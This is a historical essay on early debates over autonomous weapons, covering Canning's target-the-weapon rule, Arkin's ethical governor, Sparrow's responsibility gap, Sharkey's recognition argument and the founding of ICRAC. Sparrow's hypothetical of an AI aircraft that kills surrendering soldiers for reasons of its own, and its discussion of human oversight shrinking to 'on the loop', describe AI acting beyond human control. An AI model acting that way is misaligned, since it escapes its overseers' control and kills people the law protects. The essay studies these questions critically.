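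Canning proposed to let machines target machines and "let men target men". A robot could attack weapons without human authorization but would have to switch to remote control before attacking a person, using what he called a "Dial-a-Level" of autonomy. An Air Force lawyer had told him that where a gunman and his gun are both lawful targets, "legally there's no difference" between aiming at one and aiming at the other, so Canning concluded that a robot could always aim at the gun.

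In one scenario, a robot's sensors identify a rifle held by a man standing in a street. A loudspeaker warns him that the robot is about to destroy the rifle. If he holds on, the robot may use a non-lethal device, such as a beam that heats the skin, to make him let go. Then it shoots the rifle. The robot records its sensor data throughout, partly so that the army has proof if an enemy tricks it into killing someone.

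If the man drops the rifle and runs, Canning's plan has worked better than a soldier's bullet would. It also gives him a chance to surrender, which a missile does not. The Stanford students had worried that designers overlooked surrender, and Canning at least included a form of it.

A shot aimed at a rifle can still kill the man holding it to his shoulder. If it misses by a hand's width, it hits his face or chest, and if it hits the rifle, it may throw metal into both. Canning expected such deaths and called them a "secondary consequence" of attacking the weapon, because the man could abandon it and live or go on using it and die. The man still dies, even if the army describes the shot differently and its designers perhaps intended something else.

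The larger difficulty is that Canning's rule limits what the robot aims at, but whether an attack is lawful also depends on who will be hit, and a rifle does not reveal who is holding it. A rifle in the hands of an enemy soldier is a lawful target. A shopkeeper guarding his stock or a village policeman may carry the same model, and neither is a lawful target merely for having it. A wounded soldier may be lying on his rifle. Another may be holding his over his head to surrender, which makes it easier for the robot to detect. The warning doesn't settle these cases, because people may be deaf, may not speak the language or may freeze.

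The rule makes much more sense for weapons that are separate from people, such as a missile in flight or a radar some distance from its crew. Canning's other precedents included Phalanx, the Tomahawk anti-ship missile and CAPTOR, and he said that all of them attacked "the bow, or the arrow, but not the archer". This is true of Phalanx when it fires at a missile, but hardly true of a Tomahawk aimed at a ship with hundreds of sailors inside. Patriot had also killed three airmen after its computer classified their aircraft as missiles.

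The Register's *New Laws of Robotics proposed for US kill-bots* (2007) presented the scheme as a replacement for Asimov's laws, which it judged too restrictive for war. The comparison is apt. In *The Naked Sun*, a robot may destroy a warship because nobody has told it people are aboard. Canning knew people would be present and proposed that the robot aim at something other than them.

### A gun that stayed behind sandbags

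In 2007, the US Army sent three armed ground robots, called SWORDS, to Iraq. Each was a small tracked vehicle, originally made for bomb disposal, with a machine gun on top. Soldiers operated them remotely, which met the condition that officials said would make armed robots acceptable, but the Army still hardly used them. The robots stayed in fixed positions behind sandbags, and none fired in combat.

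In 2008, Kevin Fahey, the Army official responsible for ground systems, said that the gun on SWORDS had moved without a command. Early reports inferred that SWORDS had malfunctioned in Iraq and that the Army had withdrawn it. The maker and the Army then explained that the movements had happened in earlier tests and came from ordinary faults such as a loose wire. No shots were fired and nobody was hurt. Fahey said he feared that one really bad accident could keep the Army from trying again for 10 or 20 years.

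The Army trusted Patriot too much and SWORDS hardly at all, even though only Patriot could fire by itself. This was probably partly because Scuds left Patriot crews little alternative to automation, while an infantry unit without SWORDS could use its own machine guns. It may also be because soldiers have to work beside a ground robot and would be the first people it hit, while a Patriot crew sits in a cabin miles from the people at risk. If so, soldiers' caution does little to protect people who aren't near the weapon.

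### Singer's book

SWORDS appears in *Wired for War*, a book for general readers that P. W. Singer published in January 2009. Singer, then at the Brookings Institution, interviewed drone pilots, bomb-disposal soldiers, generals, robot makers and science-fiction writers. Engineers in the book talk about *Star Trek* and Asimov. iRobot, which made bomb-disposal robots and vacuum cleaners, had taken its name from Asimov's stories. Singer also described novelists advising the armed forces. Fiction and military procurement had overlapped before, but few readers had seen so much of that overlap in one place.

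Singer reported in the book that American forces entered Iraq in 2003 with a handful of drones and no ground robots, and had thousands of each within about five years. Most of these machines carried no weapons, and people operated nearly all of them by remote control.

One chapter of Singer's book asks whether people will always be in the loop. Singer had heard the assurance that they would so often that he came to treat it as a kind of ritual. He expected it to give way through a series of exceptions that each sound reasonable. An army might let a robot shoot back when fired on, since a machine can locate a sniper faster than a person can. It might let a robot carry on when the enemy jams its radio link. And it will want one operator to handle several robots, because robots that each need their own operator don't reduce the number of people required. This is close to Adams's argument, but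 Singer emphasizes the practical requests an officer might make.

Singer was less reliable on history. He used the *Vincennes* as a case of sailors trusting a computer over the evidence, but the Navy's investigation does not support that reading, and the Patriot missile system is a far better example.

*Wired for War* brought the subject to so many people that it became harder to dismiss as a hobby for specialists. Singer set out the dangers at length but was not campaigning for a ban. Meanwhile, the Army was paying the roboticist Ronald Arkin to investigate whether software could keep a weapon within the law.

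### What "in the loop" came to mean

Six months after the book, the Air Force published an 80-page plan for uncrewed aircraft up to 2047. At its launch, General William Fraser, the service's vice chief of staff, said the aircraft were "unmanned in name only", as Government Executive's *Air Force outlines long-term plan for unmanned aircraft* (2009) reported. He meant that many people fly, repair and support them. That was true in 2009, but the Air Force's planners expected it to change.

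The U.S. Air Force planners started from the "OODA loop", a fighter pilot's model of combat in which each side observes, orients, decides and acts. The side that completes the loop faster wins. The planners predicted that by 2047 a machine could complete it in millionths or billionths of a second. People would increasingly be "on the loop", watching the execution of "certain decisions", and aircraft could make combat decisions within legal limits "without necessarily requiring human input".

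The planners, whose service expected to buy the aircraft, said political and military leaders would first have to settle whether a machine should have the power to kill, in what circumstances, with what limits, and who would be responsible for its mistakes. They wanted that discussion soon, so that the technology did not develop without it. Disarmament groups later asked much the same questions.

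The planners also wanted people to be able to override an aircraft instantly, which does not fit the rest of the forecast. A person needs about a quarter of a second to react to a signal, even without thinking. In that time, a machine that completes its loop in a millionth of a second can repeat it 250,000 times. The override could still end a battle that was going wrong, but only after the first mistake. Wiener had made this objection in 1960.

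A successor document, the U.S. Air Force's *Remotely Piloted Aircraft (RPA) Vector*, scaled the plan back to fit tighter budgets. The 2009 planners' more immediate aim had been to save staff. They hoped that letting one pilot manage several aircraft would cut the crews needed for flights to and from the target area by up to 40 per cent.

In July 2012 the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon, complained that the armed forces were using too little autonomy. Its report, *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems*, blamed poor design, weak coordination and operators who did not trust the machines. The board thought the word "autonomy" made some military leaders imagine computers acting without control. The Federation of American Scientists' *Greater Autonomy for Unmanned Military Systems Urged* assured readers that the board was not calling for Skynet "at this time".

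Most of the board's examples of neglected technology were harmless: automatic take-off and landing, route planning, and flying home after losing radio contact. The board also wanted to drop the scales of "levels of autonomy" that several Pentagon studies had used to rank machines, much as Roth did in the 1980s. One aircraft may navigate by itself while a person controls its camera, and the division of work can change several times in a flight, so the board wanted designers to ask who does which job at each stage. Its criticism applies to much of the debate. With Patriot, for example, the mode switch had two positions, but what happened to the F-18 depended on the mode, the launchers' status and what one officer understood about both.

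The board and Hawley seem to contradict each other on trust. The board wanted training that builds trust in autonomous systems, while Hawley had seen training build far too much of it. They can both be right, since crews may distrust a reliable autopilot and rely on an unreliable target classifier. But trust is useful only if it matches how well a system performs, and the board admitted that the autonomous technology then in the field had bypassed formal testing because of the wars. Troops often learned to use it in combat, so they had little basis for either trusting or distrusting it.

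Few writers challenged the importance of speed. Adams, Canning and the Air Force planners all assumed that the slower side loses. That assumption is fair for a missile a few seconds away, but it explains little about the Tornado. The crew in that case had minutes but lacked a correct identification, so a faster system would only have made the same mistake sooner.

Military writers also kept assuring readers that people would stay involved, but the role they promised shrank. Leahy described a human in the loop who selected and attacked the targets. The Air Force planners described people who monitored certain decisions and could intervene. The Defense Science Board stated that all autonomous systems are "supervised by human operators at some level". Patriot in automatic mode already met that description, because its operators were supervising it when it shot down the F-18. Four months after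 the board's statement, the Pentagon's directive of November 2012 replaced the promise with formal rules.

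## Philosophers and roboticists make it an academic dispute, 2004–2010

Philosophers had been working for five years on who would be responsible for a machine's mistakes when the Air Force's planners asked the same question in 2009. They and a few roboticists were also arguing about whether a weapon could comply with the law of war, whether it could recognise a civilian, and whether it would make governments more willing to go to war. Novelists, soldiers and CPSR's computer scientists had raised most of these worries earlier, and the academics mainly made them precise enough to check.

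### Who answers for a machine that learns

The phrase "responsibility gap" comes from Andreas Matthias, who worked at the computing centre of the University of Kassel in Germany. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, started from the ordinary rule that the maker is responsible if a machine doesn't work as the manual describes, and the user is responsible for the rest. The reason is that it is fair to blame people only for what they could control. If a man burns down his house with a candle, he is to blame, but if the candle explodes, its maker is.

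A machine that keeps learning after it is sold upsets this arrangement. Matthias imagined a Mars rover that films the ground it crosses, records how difficult each stretch was, and uses those records to steer. One day it drives into a hole. The operator on Earth did not steer it there, and the programmer can show that the program worked as intended and that the rover was relying on experience gathered on Mars. In another example, a lift in an office tower learns the building's traffic patterns and leaves an executive waiting half an hour on the 34th floor, which costs his company a lot of money. The lift can improve only by trying things out, so Matthias regarded some errors as part of learning rather than as defects. He wrote that even if 97 per cent of lifts run close to their best, that guarantees nothing about a particular one.

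Matthias described programmers gradually losing control. Someone who writes rules, as the builders of expert systems did in the 1980s, can read and correct them. A neural network stores what it has learned across a large table of numbers that nobody can interpret directly, so its designer can only test it from outside. If it keeps learning in use, those tests go out of date. Matthias mentioned missiles once, in a list. He thought society could no longer do without learning machines, so he called for new moral and legal rules rather than a ban.

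Santoni de Sio (2021) credits Matthias with introducing the responsibility gap, though parts of the problem were older. Sheckley's fictional watchbirds had kept learning until their makers could no longer control them, and SIPRI had worried in the 1970s that an automated attack involved too many people for anyone to take the blame. In Matthias's version, nobody would be to blame even if only two people were involved, both of them careful, one who built the machine and one who switched it on.

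### The soldiers who had surrendered

Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University in Australia, applied the problem to war. He recalled that he had been writing about robot pets such as Sony's Aibo when he noticed how much robotics research the armed forces funded (Sparrow 2010).

In *Killer Robots* (2007), Sparrow imagined an aircraft run by artificial intelligence that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. The aircraft understands the situation and has not malfunctioned. It kills them for reasons of its own, perhaps because guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would be charged with a war crime, so Sparrow asked who should be put on trial when the aircraft does it.

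The programmers deserve blame if they were careless. But they may have warned the buyers that the machine sometimes attacks the wrong targets, in which case the buyers accepted the risk. More importantly, a machine that learns can make choices that its programmers did not predict or want. Sparrow thought that blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

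Armed forces prefer to hold the commander responsible, as they do when an artillery shell lands in the wrong place. Sparrow accepted this for the weapons of 2007, but not for a machine that really chooses its own targets. He argued that orders would influence such a machine but not determine its actions, so the commander would take the blame for a decision he had not made.

The remaining candidate for blame was the machine itself. Sparrow argued that we can blame someone only if we can imagine punishing them, and that punishment has to make them suffer. An army could dock a robot's wages or destroy it, but this would be punishment only if the robot suffered in a way that could move people to pity. A robot that could suffer in that way would have the moral standing of a person, and sending it to war in a soldier's place would only replace one death with another.

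Sparrow compared autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who make enough of their own decisions that their commanders don't fully control them, but who are too young to be blamed. He expected the machines to stay in that position for the foreseeable future.

Sparrow thought responsibility mattered because accepting it for killing an enemy is the least respect an attacker owes. Without it, he wrote, "we treat our enemy like vermin". He thought a dead soldier's family was entitled to know who killed him and why. An army could hold the commander responsible for everything the weapon did, but it would then sometimes punish officers for acts they could not control. He concluded that using such weapons would be unfair either to the people they kill or to the officer in charge.

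Sparrow did not expect a human in the loop to prevent this for long. The manager of the Army's Future Combat Systems programme assured him that a person would approve every shot, but he argued, much as Adams had, that speed and jamming would gradually weaken that promise.

### Whether a commander can answer for it

Sparrow's argument is weakest on the commander's responsibility. Officers already answer for weapons they cannot fully predict. If one shell in 200 lands on a village beside the target, an officer who fires 400 shells can expect to hit the village about twice, without knowing which shells will do it. He is responsible for taking that risk, and if the expected harm to civilians is excessive, he has broken the law of war. Nobody has to show that he chose which house to destroy. An officer who launches a weapon that attacks surrendering soldiers once in 200 missions seems to be in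 the same position.

Sparrow replied that this is a peculiar way to treat weapons that their makers advertise as smart. He argued that if autonomy meant only unpredictability, the most autonomous weapons would be the least reliable, whereas armies buy them hoping they will be more accurate than shells. This is true, but it does not show why the officer who launched such a weapon should escape blame.

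Matthias's paper suggests a better answer. A gunner has tables that show how widely shells scatter, and those tables stay accurate from month to month. No such table exists for a weapon that has learned since its last test, so its commander may not know the risk at all. But an officer who uses a weapon with an unknown error rate is reckless, which is a good reason to blame him. Phil Lemmons had made almost this point in *Byte* in 1985.

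The responsibility gap therefore narrows to cases where the designers, testers and commander all took proper care and the machine still did something nobody could have expected. Sparrow accepted that war involves unavoidable accidents, and objected only to weapons that typically make it impossible to hold anyone responsible. Whether an autonomous weapon would do this depends a good deal on its design. If it stops learning before it leaves the factory, its users can at least measure how often it goes wrong.

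Sparrow's argument also covers fewer weapons than his paper's title suggests. The machine in his example has beliefs and reasons and can revise them. Harpy, which dives on whatever radar it finds, has neither, and Sparrow wrote that such weapons raised no ethical questions beyond those of other long-range weapons.

Other philosophers tried to close the responsibility gap. Schulzke argued in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* that the military chain of command already shares out responsibility, so nobody needs to find a single culprit. Champagne and Tonkens (2015) proposed in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare* that someone could agree in advance to take the blame in exchange for the prestige of an office. The dead soldier's family would then know whom to hold responsible. This also partly answers Sparrow's complaint about unfairness, since the officer would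 have volunteered, but it would still be odd to punish him for an act he had no part in.

Lemmons and the Stanford students had feared that leaders would use the computer as a false excuse. Sparrow argued that the excuse might be true, and that this was a reason not to use the weapon.

### A second opinion before firing

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, thought engineers could build restraint into autonomous weapons. The US Army Research Office paid for his work from 2006. In his final report to the Army, *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment*, Arkin (2009) describes two aims: to find out what people thought of lethal robots, and to give such robots an "artificial conscience".

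The central part of the conscience was the ethical governor, which takes its name from the device that kept James Watt's steam engine within safe limits. It sits between the software that decides what the robot will do and the hardware that does it. It works like this:

1. The robot's controller proposes an attack. The sensors have already put the target in a class, such as enemy vehicle, with a measure of how certain they are. That certainty has to exceed a threshold that people set before the mission.
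2. The governor turns the available information into simple statements, for example that the target is inside the permitted area or that it is close to a hospital.
3. It compares these with a list of prohibitions from the law of war and from the orders for the mission. If even one prohibition applies, the robot does not fire.
4. It then looks for an obligation, such as an order to attack enemy convoys. If it finds none, the robot does not fire, even though nothing forbids the attack.
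5. It tries out combinations of weapon and aiming point to find the one that does the least harm to anyone else while still destroying the target. If the harm is too great for a target of that importance, the robot does not fire.
6. A person can override the governor, but has to accept responsibility for doing so.

Arkin's team tried this in a simulation. In one test, a drone found enemy soldiers gathered in a cemetery for a funeral. A prohibition on attacking cultural property covered the cemetery, so the governor blocked the attack at step 3.

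In another test, the drone found a small convoy with a hospital to the west, a full apartment building to the north and a taxi to the south. The orders required attacks on convoys, so the attack passed step 4. For step 5, the team had made up figures for each weapon. They gave a Hellfire missile a 20 per cent chance of destroying the convoy and a 500-pound guided bomb a 90 per cent chance. The bomb would damage buildings within 500 feet and could kill soldiers within 1,000 feet and civilians within 2,000.

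Suppose the hospital is 400 feet from the convoy. A bomb aimed straight at the convoy would damage the hospital, so the governor rejects that aiming point. If the bomb lands 150 feet further east, the hospital is 550 feet from the blast and the convoy is still well inside the lethal circle. The governor then compares the likely civilian deaths with the importance of the target, which is rated from 1 to 5. At level 2, it accepts low collateral damage but not medium. In the team's test, the governor found an aiming point that spared both buildings, and it dropped the bomb there, although people in the taxi might die.

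At 550 feet, though, the patients are still far inside the 2,000-foot circle in which the bomb can kill civilians. They are safe only if the walls protect them. An officer would want to know that before agreeing to the attack, and a rule about damage to hospitals does not settle whether the patients would be safe.

The tests showed that the program could follow its rules, but not that it would identify a real convoy correctly, because the simulation supplied the identification in step 1. The team stated openly that it was assuming accurate recognition would eventually be possible. Without accurate recognition, the other steps offer little protection, because if a line of buses is labeled "enemy convoy", the governor will still select the best place to bomb them.

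People immediately compared Arkin's work with Asimov's. Route Fifty's trade magazine article *The ethics of robot warriors* (2008) introduced it through the three laws, and a reader posted the laws under Schneier's *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots* (2008). Arkin's scheme is more useful to an army than Asimov's because it begins with the law that soldiers must obey and has the robot hold fire unless it finds a reason to shoot. It still has Sheckley's problem that somebody has to write down in advance what each prohibition covers.

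Arkin also had a reply to the responsibility gap. In *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009) described a prototype that has a person accept responsibility before the mission begins. This makes it harder for a commander to deny knowing what he was sending out. It does not answer Sparrow's objection that the commander might know this and still have no control over what the weapon chose.

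### Whether soldiers behave any better

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Arkin argued that a robot could behave better than soldiers do, though not perfectly, and that this would save civilian lives. A robot does not have to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when it is unsure. It feels no anger or fear, it may have better sensors, and it could report crimes committed by the soldiers around it. He also cited the *Vincennes*, whose crew had fitted new information to what they already believed.

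Arkin also quoted Thomas Adams on future weapons that humans could not direct. Adams meant this as a warning, but Arkin used it to argue for building the machines.

His main evidence about soldiers was a 2006 report by the US Army's Surgeon General on the mental health and ethics of troops in Iraq. Among its findings:

- About 10 per cent of soldiers and marines said they had mistreated civilians, by hitting or kicking them or damaging their property when it was not necessary.
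- Only 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of marines agreed that noncombatants should be treated with dignity and respect.
- Well over a third would allow torture to save a comrade or to get important information.
- 45 per cent of soldiers and 60 per cent of marines did not agree that they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant.
- Troops with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to mistreat noncombatants.

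These are bad numbers, and people probably under-report their own misconduct. But most of the questions were about attitudes, and the acts troops admitted to were mainly hitting people and breaking property. The survey did not measure how often soldiers killed unlawfully, and there was no such figure for armed robots, so the two could not be compared on that measure. If anger and weak leadership cause much of the mistreatment, as the survey suggests, an army could also reduce it with rest, better officers and prosecutions.

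In his section on human failings, Arkin cited a well-known claim, which historians dispute, that only 15 per cent of 400 American soldiers interviewed in the Second World War had fired at the enemy. He presented this as a difficulty in creating soldiers. But reluctance to kill could equally protect everyone else, because a reluctant soldier will sometimes hesitate in front of a civilian.

In the 1980s, Fulsang and other promoters of robots had wanted machines to save soldiers' lives. Arkin argued that machines could protect civilians on the other side. This made them harder to oppose on humanitarian grounds, because critics now had to explain why civilians should face greater danger so that humans could keep making the decisions.

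### What a sensor cannot see

Noel Sharkey, a computer scientist at the University of Sheffield who had been a judge on the BBC's *Robot Wars*, did not believe anybody could build the first step of Arkin's governor. Scientists for Global Responsibility printed a list of his papers, which runs from "Automated killers and computer professionals" in 2007 to "Saying 'No!' to lethal autonomous targeting" in 2010. In the conference talk *Robots of death*, Sharkey (2008) warned that "we are sleepwalking" into a world where robots decide whom to kill.

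He expected this because the Army wanted one soldier to be able to launch a large attack by robots on the ground and in the air, and one soldier cannot steer several robots at once. The robots would have to choose for themselves, yet Sharkey (2009) argued that no robot or artificial intelligence had the sensing needed to tell combatants from innocents.

Sharkey set out the argument again in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*. Cameras and heat sensors may show that something is a human being, but little else. Laboratory systems could recognise still faces, which might help an army find a particular person in limited circumstances. He doubted that they would work on moving people in battle or from the air, and pointed out that British teenagers defeated surveillance cameras by putting up their hoods.

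Even with better cameras, a programmer would also need a definition of a civilian. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions defines civilians mostly by exclusion, as people who do not belong to the armed forces or to certain other groups of fighters. Civilians also lose their protection while they take a direct part in the fighting. A woman digging beside a road at night may be a farmer clearing a ditch or a fighter burying a bomb. A perfect picture would not settle her legal position, which depends on what she is doing and why. Soldiers get this wrong too, but they can ask her, watch her for an hour or remember that it rained the day before, which might explain the digging.

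Civilians also outnumber fighters in most towns, so even rare mistakes would produce many false targets, as they could for Patriot crews.

Dick, the experts at Lucerne and Jonathan Jacky had all raised the recognition problem in some form, but Sharkey tied it to a particular legal duty. CPSR's warning about unforeseen situations was true but hard to turn into a rule. Sharkey identified an ability a weapon must have before an army may lawfully use it against people.

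The argument also depends on the technology of its time, so better technology could weaken it, and it hardly applies to a weapon that fires only at missiles over open sea. In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow later reviewed the criticisms and concluded that none showed autonomous weapons to be inherently incapable of discrimination. He still thought that using them against insurgents or infantry in cities was unlikely to be ethical for the foreseeable future. That seems about right, and it shifts the debate from whether to allow autonomous weapons to where and against what targets to allow them.

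Another article published by Scientists for Global Responsibility attacked Arkin's project directly. Its author wrote that the number of moral problems a robot might meet among civilians "could approach the infinite", and feared that military publicists would use the promise of an artificial conscience to calm opposition to weapons that were not ready. Arkin had called his first steps "very preliminary".

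### Wars that cost less

Peter Asaro, an American philosopher, raised a worry that neither a perfect governor nor perfect sensors would remove. In an interview, *Military Robots and Just War Theory*, Asaro (2010) says that he had written his dissertation on the history of machine models of the brain and was then asked to review a book by the roboticist Hans Moravec on robots with human-level cognition.

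Philosophers usually ask separately whether a country is right to go to war and whether it fights in the right way. Arkin, Sharkey and Sparrow were arguing about how to fight. Asaro's paper "How Just Could a Robot War Be?" (2008) also considered the decision to go to war. A government that sends soldiers abroad has to expect some of them to die, and voters may turn against the war. If it can send machines instead, it loses one of its strongest reasons to try alternatives to war first.

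Suppose a country fights one war every ten years and each war kills 10,000 people, an average of 1,000 deaths a year. Robots that obey every rule cut the deaths to 4,000 per war. But they also make war easier to start, and the country now fights one every three years. The average rises to about 1,330 deaths a year, even though each war kills fewer people.

Nobody had evidence that real governments would respond so strongly. The argument also applies to body armour, cruise missiles and remotely operated drones, all of which protect the attacker's soldiers, so it is a poor reason to single out weapons that choose their own targets. Reducing the risk to soldiers also makes it easier to stop a massacre, as well as to start an unjust invasion. According to Lifeboat Foundation's *Dr. Peter Mario Asaro*, Asaro concluded that robot soldiers were neither completely acceptable nor completely unacceptable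 under the philosopher Michael Walzer's theory of just war.

*Star Trek* and the Quaker researchers at NARMIC had both raised versions of this idea during the Vietnam War. It also occurred to people who had read no philosophy. In January 2008, a commenter on Slashdot's *Examining the Ethical Implications of Robots in War* wrote that a country able to send robots was "way more likely to become 'war happy'", and admitted having only glanced at Arkin's 117-page report. Asaro added a distinction between the decision to fight and the conduct of the fighting, which shows why Arkin's work could not answer the objection.

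### The Navy pays for a list of risks

In December 2008, three scholars at California Polytechnic State University gathered these worries and several others into *Autonomous Military Robotics*, a document for the Office of Naval Research. Lin, Bekey and Abney (2008) accepted much of Arkin's case. They agreed that a robot need not be morally perfect, only better than people at avoiding war crimes, and called this "a low standard to satisfy". They also thought programming a robot to follow the law might be harder than it first appeared.

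Their list of dangers was longer than anyone else's. An enemy might capture or hack robots and use them against their owners. A serious malfunction might leave "robots gone wild". A robot might refuse a legitimate order. One that recorded everything the soldiers around it did and reported it to headquarters, as Arkin hoped robots would, might damage trust within the squad.

Fiction and games had already covered runaway and hijacked machines, but the report on squad loyalty had no obvious precedent. Lin and colleagues also added a way to judge whether a risk was acceptable, based on whether the people in danger have consented, whether they knew what they were agreeing to, who they are, how likely and serious the harm is, and who decides. By these criteria, a soldier who serves beside an armed robot is in a very different position from a villager who happens to live on its route.

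They noted that the Pentagon's plan for uncrewed systems from 2007 to 2032 never used the word "ethics". They said openly that they wanted to guide research, not "to encumber" it, and to head off a public backlash like the one against genetically modified food. The Navy was therefore paying for a warning partly so that the work could continue. That does not make the warnings wrong, but it helps explain why the report recommended care and further study when someone else might have argued for prohibition from the same list.

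The acknowledgements show how small the field was. They thank Arkin, Asaro, Canning, Sharkey and Sparrow.

### What 430 people thought

Arkin's Army project also produced one of the first opinion surveys on the subject. *Lethality and Autonomous Systems* (Moshkina and Arkin, 2007) compared attitudes to a human soldier, a robot under a soldier's control and an autonomous robot. Moshkina and Arkin tested the questions on 20 people, then recruited respondents through robotics conferences, newsgroups and magazines. Half the versions asked about the soldier first and half about the autonomous robot first, so that the order would not bias the results.

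They received 517 responses, of which 430 were complete enough to use. Of those 430 respondents, 234 had experience in robotics research, 127 had military experience, 69 had policymaking experience and 116 had none of these. Some belonged to more than one group. The researchers had also emailed 268 legislators in Georgia and Oregon, and 13 replied.

The percentages who agreed or strongly agreed that each was acceptable were:

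| | Average of six military roles | Situations that involve taking life | Crowd control | Reconnaissance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human soldier | 85 | 68 | 78 | 91 |
| Robot under a soldier's control | 73 | 56 | 54 | 93 |
| Autonomous robot | 51 | 33 | 30 | 85 |

Respondents objected little to autonomy in a scouting robot but strongly to autonomy in a robot facing a crowd. This pattern is more consistent with Sharkey's concern than with a general dislike of robots. Two thirds wanted robots to meet higher ethical standards than soldiers, and 59 per cent thought a robot should be able to refuse an unethical order. On Asaro's question, 69 per cent expected robots to make wars easier to start and only 5 per cent harder.

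The answers about blame are awkward for Sparrow's argument. If an autonomous robot killed someone by mistake, 77 per cent of respondents would hold senior military authorities significantly responsible, 71 per cent the designer and 58 per cent politicians. Another of the answers was that 41 per cent would also blame the robot, which Sparrow thought made no sense. These opinions cannot prove that the blame would be fair, but they suggest that the public would not easily accept that nobody was responsible.

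Moshkina and Arkin acknowledged that their sample was far from representative. The typical respondent was an American or western European man in his twenties or thirties who liked technology, and 11 per cent of respondents were women. Of the 87 people who gave incomplete answers, 43 per cent stopped where the survey began asking when it was acceptable to use soldiers and robots. If they left because the subject disturbed them, as the researchers suspected, the published figures probably overstate acceptance.

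Moshkina and Arkin wanted to "understand, define, and shape expectations" about robots in war. Critics of the artificial conscience had reason to notice the word "shape," because shaping opinion on an army's behalf goes beyond the ordinary social science of measuring it.

### A committee for robot arms control

Some of the critics decided that papers were not enough and founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC). openDemocracy's *How scared are people of killer robots and why does it matter* dates the founding to 2009. Bolton, Nash and Moyes name Sharkey, Asaro, Sparrow and Jürgen Altmann, a German physicist who worked on arms control, among the founders. The critics wanted a place to work out how governments could regulate robotic weapons, and they later tried to persuade disarmament groups.

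In September 2010, most participants at an ICRAC workshop in Berlin backed a joint statement. It declared that machines should not decide on the use of force, and that at least one person must be personally responsible and legally accountable for each such decision. It warned, as Wiener, CPSR and Adams had, that faster weapons were leaving people less able to make responsible decisions. It also called for limits on remotely operated weapons, which the later campaign against killer robots mostly did not address.

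These arguments were not new, but no earlier group of specialists had used them to demand arms control on weapons that choose their own targets. The effect of the Berlin demand for an accountable human depended on whether anyone could fairly answer for an autonomous weapon. Sparrow argued that nobody could, which would make the demand a ban, but if commanders can answer for such weapons as they do for artillery, an army could meet it by having a commander sign for their use.

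## Why disarmament groups first refused the issue and then took it up, 2007–2013

In the years after academics founded ICRAC, its members asked for help from the disarmament groups behind the treaties against landmines and cluster bombs. These charities and campaign organisations knew how to bring governments to a negotiation. They refused at first, but by October 2012 some had changed their minds and were planning a campaign for a ban on autonomous weapons.

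The best evidence about this change comes from Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts. For *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016), she interviewed leading campaigners and spent about two years observing campaign events. Other scholars had claimed that popular fiction influences world politics, but few had watched people at work to find out how.

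Carpenter's method is good for learning what campaigners feared and why they chose their words, but weaker for establishing causes. The people she interviewed were explaining why their profession had rejected something it now supported, and people tend to remember such decisions as more orderly than they were. She also took part in the debate, presenting her opinion research at the first CCW meeting on the subject. Interviews cannot establish what the groups would have done if nobody had made the *Terminator* films.

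### Too early and too silly

Carpenter found that science fiction at first hindered the cause. Staff of disarmament groups thought it was too early to take up the subject and feared ridicule. In *The SkyNet factor* (Good Authority, 2014), she writes that they expected people either to dismiss the issue as science fiction or to accuse them of stirring up fears from Hollywood films. She uses the term "science-fictionalization" for treating an issue as too fanciful for serious policy.

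The two worries reinforced each other. Campaigners against landmines can introduce diplomats to survivors, but in 2009 the weapons that ICRAC wanted to prevent had no victims, so most people's image of them came from films. Newspapers had mentioned *The Terminator* and *Battlestar Galactica* in stories about military robots since at least 2007.

Campaigners had reason to avoid the subject if they thought diplomats or donors would find it silly, even if they did not themselves, because a group that loses its reputation for seriousness is less useful to the causes it already has. In her earlier book, *'Lost' Causes*, Carpenter studied how influential organisations decide which issues their whole field takes up. If they all wait for one another, an issue can look fanciful mainly because no respected organisation has adopted it.

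Philip Alston, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial killing, made a similar observation. In August 2010, he told the General Assembly in his *Interim report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (Alston 2010) that anything resembling science fiction seemed "more at home in an Asimov novel or Terminator film" than in a human rights report. He also gave more ordinary reasons for the neglect. Floods in Pakistan and killings in Congo were more urgent. Most information about the weapons was in military laboratories and specialist journals, and few human rights workers had the training to understand it. Rich countries would build the machines, while poorer ones would suffer most of the harm.

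Fear of ridicule can't fully explain why the groups changed their minds, because the films were just as famous in 2012 as in 2009. The groups may also have been busy with the treaty against cluster bombs, which governments adopted in 2008 and which entered into force in August 2010. After that, people who had worked on it had more time for something new. But Carpenter's interviews make it hard to dismiss embarrassment as a minor reason.

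### What made the subject respectable

By then, American drone strikes had made robotic weapons a human rights issue. Alston devoted much of his 2010 report to targeted killings. He counted ten reported strikes near the Pakistan-Afghanistan border in the two months to the end of July, which had killed between 64 and 112 alleged militants. Nobody outside the American government could establish how many civilians had died.

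These drones were remotely operated, and Alston objected to the secrecy and the legal grounds for the killings. A rule requiring a human to approve each shot would not have prevented any of those killings. In a reply to a reader, Carpenter complained that even campaigners confused drones with autonomous weapons, although the campaign did not seek to ban armed drones with a human in the loop. The confusion probably helped the campaign at first, since drones gave people something real to picture.

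The hardware was also becoming hard to overlook. By Alston's figures, the United States had fewer than 50 uncrewed aircraft in 2000 and more than 6,000 in 2008. In Israel, remote-controlled machine guns stood on watchtowers every few hundred yards along the border with Gaza. When a sensor found a possible target, a soldier in a command centre decided whether to shoot. Alston reported that the guns had shot dozens of people and that there were plans to remove the soldier in future. In March 2010, one of these guns killed one person and injured four, and the press could not determine whether they were farmers or gunmen. This was the recognition problem Noel Sharkey had described, and it arose even though a soldier decided whether to shoot.

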